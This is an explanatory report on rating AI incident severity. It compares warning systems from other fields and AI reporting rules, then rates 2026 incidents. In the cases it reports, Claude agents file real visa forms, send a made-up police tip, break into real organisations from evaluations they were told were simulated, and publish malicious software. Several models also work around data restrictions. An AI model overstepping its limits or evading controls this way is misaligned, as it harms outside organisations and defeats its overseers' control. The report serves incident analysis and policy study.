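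Since 7 March 2013, the agency has checked whether its quick estimate might be too low. If so, it bases the first warning on the largest fault rupture expected in the area or on a preset maximum magnitude. This mostly applies to earthquakes of about magnitude 8 or more. The warning then describes the height as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving it in metres, and it can compare the tsunami to the one in 2011. Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* quotes the new wording as "the possibility of a huge tsunami". After about 15 minutes, the agency replaces the words with heights based on better measurements.

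The agency assumes the maximum because an earthquake can cut off electricity, so a corrected warning may never arrive. Without that risk, being able to correct a forecast within minutes would be a reason to start with a low one. Engineers responding to an AI incident will usually still have working phones, so this argument is weaker for them.

Better instruments reduce the need to assume a worst case. With one of the new checks, the agency could have estimated the 2011 earthquake's magnitude at 8.8 within 140 seconds, in time for the first warning.

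### Features worth copying

All three systems separate judgements about what could happen from judgements based on firmer evidence, but in different ways.

| | Possible severity | Rating on firmer evidence | When raters look again | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Emergency class | INES level | When plant conditions change | Plant staff for the class, national authorities for INES |
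| Famine | Risk of famine | Famine, on solid or reasonable evidence | By the end of the projection period | Analysts in each country; the Famine Review Committee checks any famine finding |
| Japanese tsunamis | "Huge" or "High" | Height in metres | After about 15 minutes | The Japan Meteorological Agency |

Separate labels are useful only if readers know what evidence each one requires. The IPC makes this clearest for confirmed famine, where "reasonable evidence" means two thresholds and a judgement about the third. The nuclear triggers are even more precise. None of the three systems gives readers a probability for the worst case, although students in the road-salting experiment made better decisions when they saw a probability.

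Setting a review date keeps a worst-case rating from staying in place just because nobody wants to be the one to lower it. The Baidoa label covered a period ending in December, and analysts updated it a month early when new data came in. In the clinic case, the company could announce on Monday night that Level 2 was confirmed, that Level 4 was possible because six hours of logs were missing, and that it would review both ratings by noon on Tuesday. If the logs were still missing at noon, the company would have to say so.

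Somebody also needs the authority to raise or lower each rating. Staff at a nuclear plant can declare an emergency without waiting for the regulator because they have only 15 minutes to decide. Famine analysts have more time but face more political pressure, so a committee of outsiders checks their most serious findings. A government or an army may prefer a lower rating, and so may a company whose own AI agent has broken into a clinic's systems. The committee's power is limited, though. The IPC leaves declaring a famine to governments and international agencies, and a government can reject the analysis, as Sudan's did.

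### What a second label costs

Two labels are harder to explain than one, and the IPC's vocabulary is already confusing. "Phase 5" means "famine" when analysts apply it to an area and "catastrophe" when they apply it to a household. The World Peace Foundation's table lists 30% of Gaza's people in Phase 5 in March 2024, but famine in the north was only projected, because famine also depends on malnutrition and deaths. In 2022, the IPC renamed "famine likely", which sounds like a forecast, to "famine with reasonable evidence". People who work on hunger can still get the details wrong. Action Against Hunger describes the malnutrition threshold as three in ten people, but it applies only to children under five.

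The press may report only the higher label, as some reporters did with swine flu. Headlines about famine in 2026 were somewhat better. Schoenthaler's Reuters story kept the word "risks" in its headline, possibly because the caution is part of the label. A reporter can shorten "reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths" to "65,000 deaths", but "risk of famine" is already short. Readers can also miss the lower label. AP's *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026) reported that conditions were still at crisis levels, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence of the headline would have missed this.

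Raters can also overuse the second label. Adding a "possible" rating has little downside for them, and leaving it off can be embarrassing, so they may attach it to everything. The IPC limits this by requiring a realistic chance of famine, but Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan were all still at risk in the middle of 2026, and it is hard to maintain urgency about a warning that lasts for months.

Publishing the two ratings together can weaken the warning. In 2011 the Japan Meteorological Agency announced the first tsunami waves as they reached the coast, including one of 0.2 metres. It later concluded that some people may have decided from such small numbers that they didn't need to leave. During a major tsunami warning, it now replaces any coastal measurement of one metre or less with "Currently Observing". A hosting firm that reads "Level 2 confirmed, Level 4 possible" might likewise focus on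 the Level 2 and wait until morning to change its passwords.

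## What AI incident rules require before an event counts as serious

Before the company in the clinic case chooses a severity level, it has to determine whether it must report the incident. Most AI laws apply something close to the confirmed-evidence rule, under which somebody must already have suffered harm. US federal agencies also count events that hurt nobody, but their guidance is voluntary.

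Sidhu and colleagues set out the legal definitions side by side. The table compares them with two US federal documents from October 2026.

| Rule | What counts | Harm that has not happened | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident", defined by harm or a breach of rights law | Does not count | 2, 10 or 15 days | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
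| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": three triggers based on harm, one on deception by a model | Counts only under the deception trigger | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | The same as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OECD definitions | An "AI incident", defined by harm | Has its own term, "AI hazard" | None | Shared vocabulary, not law |
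| US agencies' key practices | A "control incident": an agent breaks its operator's limits | Counts; near misses have a separate definition | Voluntary | Version 1.0 published in October |
| White House demand | Any incident involving a company's models | Not stated | "Immediately" | Announced in October, with no stated penalty |

The California and New York dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the European ones from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, so few companies are likely to have to meet its deadlines before December 2027. The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

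Enforceable deadlines are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that state both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report. The EU has two of them, Article 73 and an article added in 2026 with the same deadlines and fines.

### What the laws count as harm

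Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The infrastructure test is demanding because the disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious. If an AI system cut off a city's water for a day and engineers then restored it, the event might not qualify under this test, even if the city came close to something worse. The test for fundamental rights is much easier to meet, since a company can breach a legal duty without anyone measuring the damage.

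The Act requires that harm has occurred, but it accepts some uncertainty about the cause. Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, suspecting a link is enough. The provider can also send an incomplete report and complete it later. The IAEA similarly allows for uncertainty in the case of the hospital electrician who was only "probably exposed".

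California's law applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Three of its triggers require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

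The law, as signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The definition therefore treats incidents unevenly. It covers a case where a model escapes its developer's control and breaks one person's wrist, but it doesn't cover the theft of a leading model's weights until somebody gets hurt, even though the worst plausible outcome of the theft is far more serious than a broken wrist.

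The deception trigger is the exception because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply if the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The deception itself must have happened, much as core damage must have happened in the INES test for barriers. "Materially increased" has no numerical threshold, so two developers could disagree about whether to report the same deception.

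New York adopted California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of its RAISE Act used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident by harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. Having two categories is a little like the famine analysts' separate labels, and it avoids the need for a single rule. But "hazard" covers both events whose outcome nobody knows yet, which might need an urgent response, and events that investigators know did no damage, which only offer lessons for the future.

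### When the clock starts

European rules give companies two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. The deadline for infrastructure is shorter than the one for deaths, probably because infrastructure failures can spread while the authorities wait.

California uses possible harm to set the reporting deadline. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the event must first meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so an imminent danger that involves neither actual harm nor a deceptive model does not, on its own, trigger either deadline.

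These differences matter if harm is still growing. Harm that doubles every week would grow by about 10% in 24 hours and 35% in 72 hours. In 15 days it would more than quadruple.

The deadlines limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were notified in early October. Even an immediate report would not have reached the police until late September.

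Automated monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research that found people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of failures in generative AI cloud services. A company with poor monitoring could therefore meet every deadline and still report months after the harm.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, backed by fines. If the clinic were in the EU, it would probably have to report the exposure of patient records to a data protection authority well before Article 73 required a report about the AI system.

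### Broken controls without a victim

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA) proposed a definition that doesn't depend on harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The document calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the current administration's term.

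The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or human oversight. These actions "may or may not affect an external party". An agent that breaks out of its test network can therefore cause a control incident even if it touches nothing else.

The word "uninstructed" excludes cases where an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. The clinic's hosting firm would see the same unauthorised login whether or not the agent had been instructed. On Monday night the company's staff might not know whether it had been, so they could be confident about what the agent did but unsure whether to call it a control incident.

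The agencies define a near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This is a step further from harm than the usual meaning, which Wei and Heim (2025) use in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The two definitions classify the same events differently:

| Event | Wei and Heim | US agencies |
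|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the open internet connection before the agent uses it | Near miss, if harm could have followed | Near miss |
| The agent leaves the test network, but the clinic's defences block it | Near miss | Control incident |
| The agent enters the clinic's server and copies records | Harm event | Control incident |

A researcher who added up near misses from two companies using different definitions would be counting different things. Wei and Heim noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, and the federal guidance has added another definition.

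The guidance largely leaves each organisation to decide how to rate severity. It advises organisations to set clear criteria and severity scores for both control incidents and near misses. For control incidents, it suggests factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the organisation. It lists "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. For now, two companies could both follow the guidance and rate identical incidents at different levels.

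This advice is harder to apply to near misses. A company can't rate a near miss by its actual impact because the incident never happened, so it has to judge what could have followed and how likely that was. "Reasonably foreseeable", like the UK's reasonable worst case, has no numerical cut-off.

Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, takes another approach in its incident response framework, which includes observability, roughly whether people can see what the system is doing, and controllability, whether they can contain it, among its criteria. It reasons that an organisation that doesn't know how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than necessary. In the clinic case, staff would be able to assess both criteria on Monday night, because they were missing six hours of logs and could check whether they could switch the agent off. Both facts affect how dangerous it would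 be to wait, though neither shows how severe the harm is.

Other federal work covers a wider range of events. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the institute's report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guidelines for cybersecurity incident response and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

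### The White House demand

About a week before the agencies published their guidance, the White House took a broader and less precise position. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had submitted false information to government systems. In response, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force called disclosure "not optional" and said it would not tolerate delayed notification.

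The task force's statement doesn't define an incident or set a minimum severity. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a case in which a user asked an AI agent to check the price of eggs and it bought some. Taken literally, the statement would apply to this case. The task force presumably doesn't want reports of anything so minor, but a company has to guess where the lower limit is.

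Curi and colleagues also point out that the statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalties. According to Hoefer, the task force later asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

### The clinic case under each rule

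The invented incident shows how much the definitions differ. The table is based on three assumptions: each rule applies to the company and its agent, nobody was injured, and the agent didn't deceive its developer.

| Rule | Monday night: one server entered, logs missing | Friday: logs show records copied from all 40 other servers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uncertain; depends mainly on whether the login breached privacy duties | Probably a serious incident, as a breach of rights law |
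| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless damage reaches the catastrophic threshold |
| OECD | Probably an incident at one clinic and a hazard for the other 40 | Incident |
| US agencies | Control incident | Control incident |
| White House | Disclose immediately | Disclose immediately |

The exposure of three million patients' records would be Level 4 on the company's scale, but the two state laws would probably not require a report even after everyone knew the facts. This is because the laws count deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and a very large privacy breach may involve none of them.

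*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, discusses how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

With a high threshold, officials receive fewer reports, and each one is more likely to deserve attention. Developers also know that an ordinary software failure won't put them in breach of the law. But the lack of a report in California is weak evidence that an event was minor, so nobody should treat "not reportable" as a low severity rating.

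### How MIT's tracker rates harm

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate severity, but only after someone has submitted the incident to the public AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of the tracker's 13 categories of harm come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

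An incident can rate high in one category and Negligible, the lowest level, in the other 12. If the agent in the clinic case copied every patient record, the privacy rating might be high while the rating for physical harm remained Negligible. Separate ratings preserve more information than a single level, but readers who want to rank incidents still have to decide how to compare a privacy breach with an injury.

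The tracker's standard of evidence is closer to "reported" than to "confirmed". The database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", and anyone can submit a report. MIT warns that the reports vary in quality and detail, and that voluntary submissions bias the sample. A false allegation could therefore produce too high a rating, and the rating would leave out any unreported harm.

Although the database admits near misses, the tracker rates them Negligible, so somebody who searched it for severe incidents would not find them.

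MIT's description of the scale gives no rule for harm that a report implies but doesn't state. Suppose an article says that a hospital's AI system gave wrong doses for a week but doesn't mention any patients. One rater might infer that some patients were harmed, while another might enter Negligible because the article reports no injury. MIT says the model's ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts' ratings agree with each other. That is encouraging evidence of consistency, but it would mean less if the experts often disagreed.

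The tracker also gives a confidence score for each classification, but a classification can score high even if the report behind it is wrong. Another taxonomy used with the same database comes closer to stating the quality of the evidence, because each label for the cause of a failure is marked "known" or "potential". Sidhu and colleagues propose something similar for official reports, in which companies would mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. The clinic's staff could then mark the entry for one server as known and the entry for the other servers as unknown, and regulators wouldn't have to interpret a blank as zero.

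MIT says its ratings don't capture diffuse harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs. A thousand small incidents could each be rated Negligible and still add up to serious harm, which is one argument for collecting reports of minor events too.

### The case for reporting near misses

Supporters of near-miss reporting mainly want to learn before someone gets hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that in other fields, governments already collect reports of near misses, equipment faults and other hazards. They do this to find patterns, warn users and improve rules, so it doesn't much matter whether a particular event caused damage.

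This argument is stronger when serious incidents are rare. Suppose a regulator normally sees one serious incident a year and then sees two. Even if nothing had changed, two or more would occur by chance in about 26% of years. If the same regulator normally saw 30 near misses a year and the total doubled to 60, a total that high would occur by chance only about once in a million years. The regulator would have good grounds to investigate before a third serious incident occurred.

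That calculation assumes that near misses have the same causes as serious incidents and that companies report near misses consistently. If a new law or a well-publicised breach made companies more willing to report, the total could double without any change in safety. To interpret the total, regulators would need to know how many agents were running and how closely companies were watching them.

According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. CSET researchers have argued for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a mandatory system aimed at potential threats to national security, and groups frontier AI development with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. But it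 would cover only incidents after deployment, so it would miss the clinic case, where the agent was still in testing, and the pre-deployment stage that the US guidance is mainly about.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses near-miss coverage as one of five criteria for judging governments' incident-reporting rules, separate from whether reporting is legally required. The EU meets the legal requirement but not the near-miss criterion, because its mandatory reports cover only realised harm.

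International sharing may increase the need for a common definition. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for reporting AI incidents across borders so that countries and companies could learn from each other's serious incidents and emerging risks (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). If participating countries used their existing definitions of "serious", some would share the clinic incident on Monday and others might never share it.

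### Volume, cost and legal exposure

AI agents could produce far more near misses than reactors or aircraft do. The US agencies advise developers to design their security on the expectation that agents will "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses. In a hypothetical case, if a company ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 led to a near miss, it would have 100 to review daily. At half an hour each, the reviews would occupy about six people full time, not counting any regulator's work. Even a much lower rate could overwhelm a small public office.

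Sidhu and colleagues accept that a wider reporting duty would burden companies and authorities, particularly if people have to read each report. Automated sorting could help, and a regulator could accept monthly totals for common, minor events. But totals omit details that investigators would want, so somebody would still have to pick out the unusual cases.

Legal exposure may be harder to solve. Hoefer notes that a candid report can record what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. That information could help engineers elsewhere prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it against the company.

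A company may decide that not reporting an incident is cheaper, even when reporting is mandatory. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Suppose a report would cost a company $100,000 in legal work and risk, and failing to report a qualifying incident would always bring the maximum fine. By the cost–loss rule, the company should report if there is at least a 10% chance that the incident qualifies. If only one in five unreported incidents were discovered, the threshold would rise to 50%. At the same rate of discovery, New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations would lower the threshold to about 17%.

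Companies have even less incentive to report a near miss. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and the companies that agents had breached. A near miss usually has no victim to make it public. If the AI company says nothing, probably nobody will find out, whereas a report creates new evidence.

Confidentiality could reduce this problem. The California report notes that some reporting systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the regulator responded, and customers may not learn about a weakness that affects them. A regulator could publish the technical lesson without naming the company, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess which one it was.

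A common compromise is to require reports of serious harm and invite reports of everything else. Jeanmarie, a speaker quoted by Bloomberg Government, suggested mandatory reporting for events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, with voluntary reporting of near misses. Wei and Heim draw on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to consider the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

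This would keep the number of reports manageable and spare companies from penalties over ambiguous near misses. But companies would choose which near misses to share. They might readily report an agent that a firewall stopped immediately, since that makes their safeguards look good, and not disclose one that they found only by luck.

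## Recent AI incidents rated by both rules

In 2026, companies disclosed several AI incidents in enough detail for outsiders to rate them under both the confirmed-evidence and worst-case rules. In most of them, Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, acted on a real website or network when its developers had not intended it to.

### An illustrative scale

The scale below is only an illustration. It adapts the one from the invented clinic case, adding harm to people and putting minor nuisances at Level 1 so that a junk form doesn't rank alongside a break-in.

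| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 1 | No effect outside the developer, or a nuisance that costs other people a few hours |
| 2 | One outside organisation broken into or disrupted, with damage it can repair |
| 3 | Several outside organisations broken into or disrupted, lasting damage to one, or one person seriously hurt or wrongly arrested |
| 4 | A death, private records of over a million people exposed, or losses above $100 million |
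| 5 | More than 1,000 deaths, or losses above $10 billion |

A confirmed-evidence rating here requires about 95% certainty that the harm reached a given level, and a worst-case rating requires about a 5% chance that it did. These probabilities are rough judgements. Each case has two pairs of ratings, one based on what people knew when they first learned of it and the other on what was public in early December 2026.

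### False forms on government websites

Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). They filed one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that officials had not processed any of them when the error came to light.

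The confirmed harm is Level 1, because the department had to delete some junk applications. The worst case has also been Level 1 from the start, because an incomplete application is unlikely to lead to a decision about anyone, and 20 of them would not disrupt a government department.

The second case could have done more damage. Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, in which it "recalled" seeing someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms.

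Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. At that point the confirmed harm was Level 1, since nobody at the company knew of any effect. The reasonable worst case was Level 2, because detectives might have spent days on a false lead. A wrongful arrest would be Level 3, but the tip named nobody, so the chance of one was probably well below 5%.

The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, so both ratings are now Level 1. The police could have told Anthropic this at any time, and the worst case stayed at Level 2 for those nine days only because the company didn't contact them until 7 October. A company that delays notifying a victim until it knows more may be missing facts that only the victim can provide.

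The police didn't explain why the tip went to spam, so it isn't clear how close anyone came to reading it. The spam filter may be a working safeguard that reliably catches automated messages, or it may have caught this one by luck, in which case the next false tip could reach a detective.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers these cases and others, such as models working around restrictions on paid data. The company judged that all of them had "minimal real-world impact". It still cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The White House demand for immediate disclosure also followed the visa applications and the police tip, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20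 Visas* (2026).

Those responses are strong for two Level 1 events, but they make sense given the behaviour. An agent that files a harmless form by mistake might file a harmful one next time, just as the tornado that crossed empty land in Nebraska could have wrecked a town. Each level here describes a single event, so it leaves out the risk that the same behaviour will cause harm later.

### Claude models in real systems

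On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in three incidents found among 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had broken into real organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

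The circumstances were much like those of the invented clinic case. Anthropic had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The harm varied between incidents.

**Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The confirmed evidence supports Level 2. The worst case in July was Level 3, because the credentials might have worked on other organisations' systems. Anthropic's September assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Level 3 is still plausible, because the damage was lasting unless the company could restore those records.

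**Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database. The 15 systems probably belonged to several organisations, so the confirmed harm is Level 3. On the day of discovery, a worst case of Level 4 was just about plausible, because a security company may hold sensitive data on many customers and 14 other systems had run the same code. A rater with a 10% cut-off might well have stayed at Level 3. By September, Anthropic had studied the incident closely and still described credentials leaking from only one system, so the worst case is now Level 3 too.

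**An internal research model** broke into one company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. The confirmed harm is Level 2. In July the worst case was Level 3, because the model had scanned about 9,000 possible targets and might have entered others. Anthropic's later, much wider search found no sign of other break-ins, which lowers the worst case to Level 2.

**An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** caused the January incident. According to the September assessment, it broke into "third parties" after it could not abort its task. If "third parties" means more than one organisation, the confirmed harm is Level 3. Anthropic's preliminary view was that this incident was no more severe than the other three, so the worst case is also Level 3. It is the least investigated of the four, and its rating is the most likely to change.

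The two rules' ratings differ by at most one level in these four incidents, but by two in the clinic case. This is mainly because Anthropic had transcripts of what its models did, while the clinic's staff were missing six hours of logs.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, when it had found only transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet. It confirmed the three incidents the next day. Pausing tests for a day does much less harm than letting another model attack a real company, so a low cut-off was right for that decision.

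### A new explanation for the same harm

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as intended. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and this claim often appeared in their written reasoning.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. It now thought the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

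This was the largest revision in any of the cases, but it doesn't change any of the severity levels, because the same companies lost the same data whether the cause was a bad network setting or a reckless model. It does change the chance of a repeat. A company can fix a network setting in an afternoon, but a reckless model may do damage wherever another safeguard fails.

In the July report, Anthropic could have described the harm as known and its explanation of the cause as provisional. That would have been just as quick, and Anthropic would have had nothing to retract.

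Anthropic could also study what might have happened by running the event again, which investigators of reactor accidents and tornadoes cannot do. Its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop seems to have been lucky, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

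These reruns let raters base a worst-case rating on evidence rather than imagination alone. The research model's incident is Level 2 by its actual harm, but most versions of it would have gone further. In a separate reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

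A frequency measured in one setting may be useless in another. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A rater who had applied the first figure to the second test would have been wrong by a factor of several thousand, although the two counts cover different kinds of action and many of the 141,006 runs involved other models.

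### The outages of November 2026

In the Claude cases, people knew that AI was responsible but had to work out the harm. During the technology outages of 11 to 17 November, everyone could see the disruption, but nobody knew at first whether AI or an attacker was involved.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list seven failures in seven days:

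- 11 November: Microsoft's email and workplace tools
- 13 November: the Federal Aviation Administration's network, which led to the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years
- 16 November: JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines
- 17 November: Apple, Marriott and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA).

Regardless of cause, these disruptions together were at least Level 3, but they had no confirmed level as AI incidents because there was no evidence that an AI system had caused them. The alarming interpretation was a coordinated attack, perhaps with AI doing much of the work. A cautious rater on 17 November might have given that a 5% chance, and an attack on aviation and banking could easily cost more than $100 million, so the worst case was Level 4.

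How suspicious the cluster looked depends on how often such failures normally happen. Suppose large outages occur independently. If one a week is typical, seven or more would occur in the same week about once in 230 years. If three a week is typical, that would happen about once every 30 weeks. Few people watching the news would have known which rate was closer to the truth. The failures could also have had a shared cause other than an attack, such as many organisations rushing to install security updates.

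That was part of the explanation. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA outage to patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Microsoft blamed its own outage on a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. By 19 November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues were reporting that the administration saw "zero" indication of a link between the outages or of an attack.

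AI therefore had an indirect part in one of the seven, because its discoveries prompted people to install patches that knocked a network offline. Calling that an AI incident would make the term too broad, since any repair of a flaw found by AI might then count. The worst case, rated Level 4, was a false alarm.

No official had issued such a rating. The outages still set off a spree of panic buying, according to Mathis (2026) in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, and an official Level 4 rating might have made it worse. Quietly telling network operators to look for intruders would have been worthwhile even at a 1% chance of an attack, and would have frightened far fewer people.

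News of a real cyberattack came on 24 November, when a source told the Associated Press that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. No evidence ties the breach to the outages, but it could easily have revived the theory of a single campaign. Anyone who had settled the outages' rating on 19 November would have needed to treat the breach as a new event.

In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) finds the lack of an attack the frightening part. That is a fair objection to ending an investigation once AI is ruled out as the cause, because systems that fail this badly during routine maintenance would presumably do no better against an attacker.

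### The ratings side by side

| Case | Confirmed, at first | Worst case, at first | Confirmed, now | Worst case, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Police tip | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 break-in | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Mythos 5 malicious software | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Research model break-in | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Early Opus 4.6 break-in | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| November outages, as an AI incident | None | 4 | None | None |

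The confirmed rating never had to rise, while the worst-case rating came down in four of the seven cases. On this record, the confirmed-evidence rule looks much better.

Much of the confirmed-harm rule's success comes from rating the Claude incidents late, after the agents had stopped and most of the harm was on record. The rule would have done worse while the incidents were happening. When Mythos 5's software first went online, its rating would have been based on no confirmed harm, but within the hour confirmed harm had reached Level 3. The registry's automated security systems in effect followed the worst-case rule. They removed the software because of what it could do, without waiting for reports of damage, which probably limited the number of affected systems.

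Seven cases are too few to compare error rates, and they aren't a fair sample. Six come from Anthropic, which reflects the company's willingness to publish more than how its models compare with others. One rater, who already knew how the cases had turned out, assigned every level, and a few of the ratings could reasonably be one level higher or lower. The first worst-case ratings are especially open to hindsight, because it is hard to forget that the police never read the tip.

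Outsiders can check only parts of the record. The Philadelphia police confirmed the dates and the outcome of the false tip. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached about the break-ins had not noticed them, so the public account comes mainly from Anthropic's transcripts. Anthropic has given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate all four.

### Three delays

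The time from an event to a settled rating has three parts: the time until someone detects the event, until the people affected hear about it, and until the rating stops changing.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to settled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days | At most 5 days |
| Earliest break-in in the July report (April) | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 44 days, still provisional |
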